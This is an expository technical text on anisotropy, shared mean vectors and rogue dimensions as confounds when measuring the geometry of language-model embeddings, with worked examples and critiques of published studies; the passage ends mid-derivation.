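# Anisotropy and Rogue Dimensions as Confounds in Measures of Representation Geometry

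## Embedding vectors, angles and what their geometry is used to show

Language models represent text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often measure the geometry of these vectors, such as which ones point the same way, which are at right angles, and how far apart they are. Anisotropy is the uneven use of directions in such a space. It can come from a shared mean, a large component in every vector that makes almost any two of them point roughly the same way. It can also come from unequal variance, when the vectors differ far more along some directions than along others. Sometimes a few coordinates have values so large that they almost entirely determine the result of a comparison; researchers call these rogue dimensions. A shared mean or unequal variance can make unrelated words look alike, and can also hide real relations.

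### From tokens to vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

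The model stores one vector for every token in its vocabulary, as the rows of a large table. Its first step is a lookup: token number 4,000 gets row 4,000. Then come the layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each has an attention step, which mixes in information from other tokens as a weighted sum, and a feedforward step, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, each step adds its output to what is already there. In slightly simplified notation, the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

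$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $f$ the feedforward output. So the vector at layer 20 is the original table row plus everything that 20 layers have added. If some component adds roughly the same vector to every token, every token carries that vector from then on, unless a later component happens to cancel it.

Older word vectors had no such layers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method behind the software package word2vec, which learns one vector per word. In one common version, training moves the vector for "apricot" toward the vectors of words that occur near it in text, such as "jam", and away from those of randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". GloVe (2014) fits its vectors to statistics of how often words occur together across a collection of text.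 Both methods produce static embeddings, in which a word like "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about a river or a loan.

A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model computes for a token at a given layer, and it depends on the surrounding text. An early example is ELMo, from *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which computes each word's vector from the entire sentence. Jurafsky and Martin give two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one because "it" was too tired and the other because "it" was too wide. A model that uses context from both sides, such as BERT, can give "it" a different vector in each sentence, but a left-to-right model can't, because it computes the vector only from the text up to and including "it", which is the same in both.

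A word with one static vector therefore has many contextual vectors, one for each occurrence at each layer. Statistics such as the mean are specific to a layer and to the texts that a researcher ran through the model.

### Dot product, length and cosine

The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ it is $12+12=24$. The norm of a vector is its length, which by Pythagoras is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ for both vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the norms, here $24/25=0.96$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (such as $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$) and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling the first vector to $(6,8)$ doubles both its norm and the dot product, so the cosine stays at 0.96.

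When word vectors are built by counting neighbouring words, frequent words get longer vectors, and the raw dot product favours them. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the vectors' lengths. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near other words in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets $(442, 8, 2)$, "digital" gets $(5, 1683, 1670)$ and "information" gets $(5, 3982, 3325)$. The cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and between "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018, which seems right.

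Counts are never negative, so the cosine between two count vectors is never negative either. For random vectors whose coordinates take both signs and which have no preferred direction, the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ coordinates. With 1,024 coordinates the standard deviation is about 0.03, so a cosine of 0.3 is nearly ten standard deviations above zero. Calling 0.3 a high similarity on these grounds assumes that the space has no preferred direction.

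A language model also takes dot products in its last step, between its final vector and each token's unembedding vector. A larger result means a more probable next token. These scores depend on length as well as angle, so doubling the final vector doubles every score. Cosine ignores length, so it is a convenient summary of the geometry but not quite the quantity the model computes.

### Mean, variance and principal components

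The mean vector of $(12,7)$, $(8,3)$, $(11,4)$ and $(9,6)$ is the average in each coordinate, $(10,5)$. Centring subtracts this mean from each vector, which leaves $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$.

The variance of a coordinate is the average squared deviation from its mean. In the first coordinate that is $(4+4+1+1)/4=2.5$, and in the second it is 2.5 as well. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, $(4+4-1-1)/4=1.5$, and it is positive because the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal:

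$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the first component runs along $(1,1)$ with variance 4, and the second along $(1,-1)$ with variance 1. Both coordinates have variance 2.5, so a direction can dominate a space without any single coordinate looking unusual. A rogue dimension, by contrast, is a single coordinate, meaning one entry in the vector.

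It is easy to confuse centring with the layer normalization that many language models apply before each step. Layer normalization subtracts from a vector the average of its own coordinates. For $(12,7)$ that average is 9.5, and the result, before any rescaling, is $(2.5,-2.5)$. Centring turns the same vector into $(2,2)$. A model can normalize at every layer and still have a large common mean. (Some models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant that leaves out the subtraction altogether, as Ferrando and colleagues note.)

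### What researchers infer from the geometry

The most familiar inference is that two words have similar meanings if the angle between their vectors is small. This is plausible because training places words that occur in similar contexts near each other, and such words tend to have similar meanings. In one set of GloVe vectors, the nearest neighbours of "frog" include "toad", "lizard" and several Latin names of frogs.

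Researchers also draw inferences from offsets, which are the differences between the vectors of paired items. Suppose "man" is $(1,1)$, "woman" $(1,3)$, "king" $(4,2)$ and "queen" $(4.2,4)$. The offset from "man" to "woman" is $(0,2)$ and the offset from "king" to "queen" is $(0.2,2)$, with a cosine of 0.995 between them. When offsets for many such pairs are parallel, researchers conclude that the space has a consistent direction for the concept, here gender. Offsets can also be used to complete analogies. For example, king − man + woman gives $(4,4)$, which is close to "queen". Mikolov and colleagues turned this into a test with 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar. Skip-gram, their best method on the questions about meaning, answered 55% of those and 59% of the grammatical ones correctly, with synonyms of the right word counted as mistakes.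 *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the often-repeated example of Madrid − Spain + France, which is closer to the vector for Paris than to that of any other word.

The test is limited as evidence for parallel offsets because its search must exclude the three words in the question. Jurafsky and Martin point out that without this exclusion, the nearest word is usually one of those three or a variant. For example, asking what is to "potato" as "red" is to "cherry" returns "potato" or "potatoes". This suggests that many offsets are short compared with the distance to the next word. If so, an offset that points only roughly in the right direction may be enough to get the answer.

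Researchers also use right angles between directions to conclude that two concepts are independent. Let $(1,0)$ be the direction for gender and $(0,1)$ the direction for grammatical number. Adding $(3,0)$ to any vector raises its dot product with the gender direction by 3 and leaves its dot product with the number direction unchanged. If the angle between the directions were smaller, moving a vector along one direction would also change its dot product with the other.

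Researchers infer that two models represent things similarly when the pattern of distances among items matches. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes measuring the similarity or distance between every pair of items inside each model, then comparing the two resulting tables. If the three distances among "cat", "dog" and "car" are 1, 5 and 6 in one model and 2, 10 and 12 in another, the patterns match perfectly, even if the models have different numbers of coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are the best-known measures of this type.

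### Confounds, and why location and spread are different ones

Each of these inferences treats a score as evidence of a structure. A confound is a property of the space that changes the score even when that structure is absent. Cui and colleagues show this in image recognition, with a confound unrelated to anisotropy. They made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding different random noise to every parameter. The first layers of the two copies had a CKA score of 0.99. The trained network and a version of it with some further training should be more alike, but their score was only 0.95. This happened because images that are similar as raw input stay similar in the early layers of almost any network, scrambled or not. After they subtracted the part of the similarity pattern that the input similarities could predict, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which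 is the expected order.

A measure therefore needs a null baseline, which is the score it gives when the structure it is meant to detect is absent. For comparisons between models, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, get this baseline by randomly re-pairing the items in one model with those in the other, and they argue that a similarity score can't be interpreted without it. The baseline is often not zero. If a measure gives the fraction of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models share, the average overlap by chance is $k/(n-1)$ among $n$ items, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. For CKA in its usual form, the baseline grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of items.

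Anisotropy can raise or distort such scores through the location or the spread of the cloud of vectors. The mean vector gives the cloud's location, and the covariance matrix describes its spread, meaning its shape around that mean.

The four vectors from before show how location affects cosine. Their mean is $(10,5)$, well away from the origin, and all six pairs have a cosine above 0.97. After centring, $(12,7)$ and $(8,3)$ are exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, while $(12,7)$ and $(11,4)$ are at right angles. The raw cosines were 0.986 for the opposite pair and 0.984 for the right-angled pair, so they also put the two pairs in the wrong order.

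The vectors $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$ have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing, but their variance is 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The cosine of any two different vectors is about 0.98 if their first coordinates have the same sign and below −0.98 otherwise. If the second coordinate held the meaning, cosine would barely reflect it. The average cosine over random pairs drawn with replacement is the most common measure of anisotropy, but here it is exactly zero and doesn't reveal the imbalance.

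Subtracting one embedding from another cancels their shared mean, so centring does not change offsets or Euclidean distances. Subtraction does not correct for differences in spread, so a dimension with large variance can still dominate the offsets. Suppose a concept raises the second coordinate by 2, once in the step from $(-10,-1)$ to $(10,1)$ and once in the step from $(10,-1)$ to $(-10,1)$. The offsets are $(20,2)$ and $(-20,2)$, and their cosine is −0.98, although the concept's effect was the same both times. Centring removes only the shared mean, while whitening also evens out the variances. A rogue dimension can need both corrections, since its mean and its variance may each be large.

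Recent papers use "anisotropy" for either property, so readers have to check which one is meant. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) addresses the "anisotropy confound" by centring, so there the term refers to a shared mean. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) also describes high-variance dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, which is a property of the spread. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) links the disagreement among its measures to their different sensitivity to anisotropy. It estimates anisotropy from the cosine similarity of random pairs, which mainly reflects a shared mean.

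## How a shared mean vector puts embeddings in a narrow cone

Vectors with a large common mean seem to fill a narrow cone when seen from the origin. The usual check is the average cosine similarity of randomly drawn pairs.

### Random pairs as a baseline

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used this average to study how much context changes a word's vector in ELMo, BERT and the left-to-right model GPT-2. The sentences came from public sentence-similarity tests, in which the same words appear in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. Ethayarajh left out words with fewer than five contexts.

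The main quantity was self-similarity, the average cosine between one word's vectors in different contexts. It is 1 if context makes no difference. A self-similarity of 0.95 therefore seems to show that context barely matters, but if two random words at that layer have an average cosine of 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh's remedy was to compute a baseline for each layer $\ell$,

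$$B_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\cos(f_\ell(x), f_\ell(y))\big],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are word occurrences drawn uniformly at random and $f_\ell(x)$ is the contextual embedding of $x$. This is the average cosine, here estimated from 1,000 random words. The adjusted self-similarity is the raw value minus $B_\ell$, which comes to −0.04 in the example.

The average cosine between two random words was clearly above zero in every layer of all three models except ELMo's input layer, which builds static vectors from a word's characters. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally had higher averages in higher layers, though BERT's average was well above its layer 12 value in layer 11.

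After the adjustment, self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, so context shapes the vectors more strongly in the higher layers. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity, even though they have few meanings. Ethayarajh therefore concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects how much its vectors vary more than the number of its senses does.

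The paper also reports that a static embedding can explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. The printed formula gives the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their single best direction. Without centring, that share would be roughly as large as the word's self-similarity or larger, so above 60% in GPT-2. But the paper's unadjusted figure is about 30% for GPT-2 and below 5% for BERT and ELMo, which suggests that the calculation subtracted each word's mean first. If so, the 5% describes variation around the word's mean, and the mean itself, an obvious candidate for a static embedding, could account for much more.

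### Why average cosine measures the mean

The cosine of two vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors, meaning the same vectors rescaled to length 1. Let $u_x$ be the unit vector of $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the same layer, the average of the dot product is the dot product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[u_x\cdot u_y] = \mathbb{E}[u]\cdot\mathbb{E}[u] = \lVert\mathbb{E}[u]\rVert^2.$$

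So average cosine is exactly the squared length of the mean unit vector. A squared length can't be negative, which is why nobody finds a layer where random words are on average clearly dissimilar. (An estimate that compares $n$ vectors only with each other can dip below zero, but no lower than $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.001 for 1,000 vectors.)

If all the vectors have the same length $r$, the mean unit vector is the common mean $\mu$ divided by $r$, and the average cosine is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/r^2$. Real lengths differ, but when they don't differ much,

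$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+V},$$

where $V$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of all coordinates. An average cosine of 0.5 means that the squared length of the mean equals the total variance, and 0.99 means that it is 99 times as large. For the four vectors with mean $(10,5)$ from the previous section, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is 125 and $V$ is 5, so the approximation gives 0.96. The exact value is 0.989. The gap arises because the lengths range from 8.5 to 13.9, which is hardly "similar".

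The vectors in the input table of GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, are a cleaner case. Their average length is 11.4, and their mean has length 11. The predicted average cosine is $(11/11.4)^2 = 0.93$, the same as the measured value. Centring reduces the measured value to 0.0024. It isn't exactly zero because centring removes the mean of the original vectors, while average cosine depends on the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to unit length.

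GPT-Neo's token embeddings share a mean vector of length 11, and the parts that distinguish them from each other have a typical length of about 3, since $11.4^2-11^2\approx 9$. The average cosine in the smallest GPT-2 model's input embedding table is only about 0.23, but this doesn't show that GPT-Neo distinguishes its tokens less well, because cosine is measured from zero, and zero is in a different place relative to the data in each table.

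However, centring does not make GPT-Neo's embedding table isotropic. The average absolute cosine is still 0.18, but it would be about 0.03 with 768 coordinates and no preferred direction. The embeddings must therefore still vary much more in some directions than in others.

Contextual vectors follow the same formula. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports two measures of anisotropy for three code models: the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs, and the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the average vector length. If the approximation is good, the squared ratio should match the average cosine. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values across layers.

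| Model | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

The match is about as close as two-digit rounding allows. Both methods measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not independent evidence of anisotropy.

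The identity also shows a problem with how Ethayarajh adjusted intra-sentence similarity, which is the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector of its sentence. Ethayarajh subtracted the same random-pair baseline from it, but a cosine with an average of many vectors is higher than one with a single vector. If the vectors have similar lengths, random words with an average cosine of $b$ have an average cosine of at least $\sqrt{b}$ with their own mean. For $b=0.3$ that is 0.55, so a random set of words would score 0.25 after the adjustment. Ethayarajh found adjusted values above 0.20 in all but one layer of BERT and ELMo, and took them as a sign that words in a sentence resemble each other. The mismatched baseline could account for a good part of those values. GPT-2 scored close to zero, which doesn't fit this explanation unless its vectors have very unequal lengths.

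In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) dispute the description of the embeddings as a cone. They argue that the embeddings drift in common directions during training, and that a simple transformation restores isotropy. Average cosine can't show whether the cloud is round or cone-shaped, because a round cloud far from the origin can have the same mean unit vector as a cone-shaped one. The difference matters because subtracting the mean restores isotropy only if the displaced cloud is round, and GPT-Neo's is not.

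### How a large constant changes the ranking of pairs

A large shared mean raises cosines and also changes what they measure, so subtracting a baseline does not fully correct for it. Subtraction would be enough if the mean raised every cosine by the same amount, which would also leave the order of the pairs unchanged.

Suppose every vector consists of the same constant $c$ along one common direction and a rest at right angles to it. Call the rests of two vectors $a$ and $b$. Their cosine is

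$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{c^2+a\cdot b}{\sqrt{(c^2+\lVert a\rVert^2)(c^2+\lVert b\rVert^2)}}.$$

If $c$ is much larger than the rests, each square root contributes a factor of about $1-\lVert a\rVert^2/2c^2$ or $1-\lVert b\rVert^2/2c^2$. Multiplying out and dropping smaller terms gives

$$\cos(x,y)\approx 1+\frac{2\,a\cdot b-\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2}{2c^2}=1-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

The cosine between the full vectors now measures the Euclidean distance between their remainders, the parts left after subtracting the shared mean. Researchers choose cosine largely because it ignores length, but this distance depends on the remainders' lengths.

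Take three words whose rests are $(1,0)$, $(5,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first two point the same way, so they have a cosine of 1, and the first and third are at right angles. Now add a third coordinate with the constant $c$ to all of them:

| Constant $c$ | Cosine of $(1,0)$ and $(5,0)$ | Cosine of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
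| 100 | 0.9992 | 0.9999 |

From $c=2$ on, the pair at right angles looks more similar than the pair with identical directions, because the order now depends on squared distance, which is 2 for the pair at right angles and 16 for the parallel pair.

Subtracting a baseline can't correct the order of the pairs, because it takes the same number off every pair at a layer. Differences between pairs also still shrink with $1/c^2$, so an adjusted difference of 0.01 can be trivial in one layer and huge in another. Dividing the adjusted score by $1-B_\ell$ would correct the scale. In the limit of large $c$, the result is 1 minus the ratio of the pair's squared distance to the average squared distance, which can be compared across layers. But this still measures distance, so a word could get a high adjusted self-similarity because its vectors lie close to the shared mean, even if their offsets from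 it point in all directions. Measuring the angles between these offsets requires subtracting the mean from the vectors before taking the cosine.

How often this matters depends on how much the rests differ in length. If they all have length $r$, then $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2r^2(1-\cos(a,b))$, and ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle. Some evidence suggests the effect can be small. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* uses interlingual local overlap to measure how often each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine come from other languages. This measure runs from 0 to 1, and across 21 models centring changed it by only 0.003 on average, even though the average cosines were very high. Because it summarises 10,000 tokens per language, many individual neighbours might have changed without affecting it. I would be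 more cautious about studies that depend on the ranking of a few words.

### Clusters inside the cone

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found it surprising that models such as BERT work so well if most of their vectors are so alike. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space), and argued that the embedding space does have isotropy when viewed differently.

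Embeddings can lie in a narrow cone and still be locally isotropic. For example, several round clouds of vectors can all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. Any two vectors then have a high cosine when measured from the origin, even though the vectors in each cloud point evenly in all directions from that cloud's centre. Subtracting the common mean only moves the origin to somewhere between the clouds, so vectors from the same cloud still share a direction. Two equally large clouds end up on opposite sides of the new origin, and the average cosine is about zero, as it was for the vectors around $(10,0)$ and $(-10,0)$ in the previous section.

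Something like this may explain a result for ELECTRA, a model with the same number of layers and coordinates as BERT. In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) applied Ethayarajh's measure and baseline to BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA. ELECTRA had a low average cosine, but a plot of its vectors showed dense, clearly separated regions. Bihani and Rayz attribute the low score to that separation. They also conclude that models that read in one direction are more anisotropic than models that read in both. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because each group has only two models and the models also differ in their training tasks.

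Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the idea of local isotropy with a measure that doesn't use cosine. For a unit direction $u$, it adds up $e^{u\cdot w}$ over all vectors $w$. The score is the smallest such sum divided by the largest, over a set of principal directions, and it is close to 1 for a perfectly isotropic space. They grouped the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm and centred each group separately:

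| Treatment | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 | 0.000003 | $10^{-174}$ |
| One common mean subtracted | 0.010 | 0.015 | $10^{-220}$ |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 0.26 | 0.60 | $10^{-47}$ |

(The GPT-2 figures are rounded to orders of magnitude.) For BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, this fits what Cai and colleagues describe, but GPT-2 remains extremely anisotropic even within clusters. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement with earlier work comes from its use of cosine. After local centring, GPT-2's vectors are spread along a line on both sides of zero, so their average cosine is near zero even though they are still anisotropic.

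Their measure also has a weakness: it depends on vector length. Shorter vectors make all the sums more equal, which pushes the score toward 1 whatever the directions are. Clustering shortens the vectors because it measures each one from a nearby centre. With one cluster per vector, every vector would be zero and the score would be exactly 1. So part of the increase for BERT and RoBERTa is automatic. Scale may also explain part of GPT-2's extreme values. In a separate test by Rajaee and Pilehvar, two occurrences of the same verb were about 50 units apart in GPT-2, compared with 14 in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa.

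### Values in newer models

Average cosines are still very high in many newer open models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, and similar values for older models (0.99 for OPT-6.7B, 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B and 0.90 for XGLM-4.5B). The lowest value among all 21 models is 0.86, at the layer where each model's representations overlap most across languages.

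A high average cosine doesn't mean that a model performs poorly. The same researchers fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension, and then tested it in other languages. Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B all have an average cosine of 0.99. The first two had average scores of 0.67 and 0.65, among the best of all the models, while OPT-6.7B scored 0.41.

The average cosine also depends on which vectors one compares. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares last-token vectors from different prompts. Their average cosine is around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 in Pythia, and it changes little from layer to layer. Earlier work on Llama found that cosines increase over the layers, but it compared tokens from the same prompt. Such tokens influence each other and share prompt-specific content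 in addition to the component common to all prompts.

Researchers often represent an entire text by the mean of its token vectors, as in the code models above. This raises the average cosine because averaging shrinks the variation around the common mean but leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, so that $V=\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The mean of 20 independent tokens has a twentieth of that variance, and the average cosine rises to $1/(1+1/20)=0.95$. Real tokens in a text are not independent, so the increase is smaller, but average cosines for pooled texts are still not comparable with those for single tokens.

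The most extreme figure comes from Mamba, a different kind of model that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running state, a block of numbers that it updates at each step. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, hoped to use this state as a summary of a sentence. In Mamba-130M, they found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states of different sentences. For example, the states for a sentence about a cat on a mat and one about quantum entanglement begin with numbers that differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

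Raising the cosine from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the angle tenfold, from 8.1 degrees to 0.81 degrees, because the cosine of a small angle is about $1-\theta^2/2$, so $\theta\approx\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$. The 0.9999 figure is uncertain. On 1,500 sentence pairs from a standard similarity test, the same paper reports 0.9992 for the final state, or 2.3 degrees. For the mean of Mamba's token outputs, it reports 0.45 on ten unrelated sentences and 0.9966 on the test pairs, and the choice of sentences seems unlikely to explain all of that gap.

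Wagh and Singh also trained a small classifier on the final states to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It labelled all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that were not. They attribute this to anisotropy, since a classifier can't easily separate inputs that are nearly identical. But a classifier of the same design, trained on the same kind of state, reached 79% accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, where chance is about 50%. So the tiny differences between the states do contain usable information, and the near-constant direction can't be the whole reason for the failure on grammar. The classifier's first step was layer normalization, which does not remove a mean vector shared across states. Centring the states first would have been a simple test of how much of the failure was due to that mean.

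## How a few rogue dimensions decide which vectors look similar

The common mean of a layer is itself a vector. Its length can come from hundreds of coordinates or almost entirely from one. To find out which, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into one part per coordinate. The contribution of coordinate $i$ to the cosine of $x$ and $y$ is

$$c_i(x,y)=\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

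and the contributions of all coordinates add up to the cosine. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, each coordinate contributes 0.48, which gives the total of 0.96. If both vectors get an extra coordinate with the value 100, that coordinate alone contributes 0.9975 to a cosine of 0.9999.

### Which coordinates produce the average cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Each model's vectors have 768 coordinates, so each coordinate would supply 0.13% of the average cosine if all contributed equally. The table shows the actual shares of the three largest contributors in the two layers of each model with the highest average cosine.

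| Vectors | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
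| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 produces practically the entire average cosine. Contributions are spread much more evenly in the static embeddings. GloVe's top coordinate still contributes about 30 times what it would if all 300 coordinates contributed equally, but this adds only 0.011 to the average cosine.

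The top contributors have means far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were always 180, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.884, so the coordinate must be much smaller for some tokens.

When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer, the average was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They conclude that anisotropy in these models is not a property of the whole space. That seems right for most of the effect, but with an average cosine of 0.25, a shared mean still accounts for about a quarter of the remaining squared length.

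### Removing coordinates and comparing the cosines

The average contribution of a coordinate depends only on its mean. For independent pairs,

$$\mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)]=\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_i}{\lVert x\rVert}\right]\right)^2,$$

which is the squared $i$-th entry of the mean unit vector. (Adding these up gives the identity for average cosine from the previous section.) A coordinate that is 100 for half the tokens and −100 for the rest therefore has an average contribution of about zero, however much it affects individual pairs.

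Timkey and van Schijndel also tested which coordinates make some pairs more similar than others. They deleted the top one, three or five contributing coordinates from every vector, recomputed the same pairs' cosines, and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the proportion of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for. If all 768 coordinates contributed about equally to cosine, deleting one would leave $r^2$ near 1.

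| Vectors | $r^2$, one removed | $r^2$, three removed |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate dominates the cosine similarity between token vectors, and the other 767 have almost no influence. Ranking pairs of tokens by similarity with and without that coordinate would give two nearly unrelated lists. The effect is much weaker early in the network. In layer 1, the $r^2$ between similarities before and after deleting one coordinate is still 0.894. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate the models' predictions in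 the same way.

Some of the published numbers look wrong. For all four language models, the values with five coordinates removed equal those with three removed, to three decimals, in every layer. For word2vec and GloVe they differ, as expected. The paper also repeats the test with Euclidean distance, and the Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures in all 13 layers (counting the input embeddings). This can hardly be a coincidence, so the 0.028 for XLNet may really belong to Euclidean distance. The BERT and GPT-2 results don't have this second problem, and they are enough to support the main finding.

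### Steady values and varying values

A coordinate with a large steady value raises all cosines, while one with a large variance determines which pairs have higher cosines than others. These can be different coordinates, as in layer 12 of GPT-2. The top contributor there supplies 76% of the average cosine, but deleting it leaves $r^2$ at 0.819. The next two supply only 21%, yet deleting them as well lowers $r^2$ to 0.232, so much of the ranking must depend on those two.

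A large constant coordinate raises the average cosine, but it also shrinks the differences between cosines and makes them depend on distances instead of angles, as the previous section derived. Timkey and van Schijndel's description of such a coordinate as leaving the variation in cosine unchanged is therefore not quite right. The shrinking doesn't affect a correlation, but the switch from angles to distances can lower $r^2$ even when the deleted coordinate never varies, so a low $r^2$ alone doesn't prove that the coordinate has a large variance. There is better evidence for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still drove the variation in cosine after the researchers had subtracted the mean.

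A large mean can also amplify a small variance. If a coordinate has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the product of its values in two independent vectors has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_iy_i)=(m^2+s^2)^2-m^4=2m^2s^2+s^4.$$

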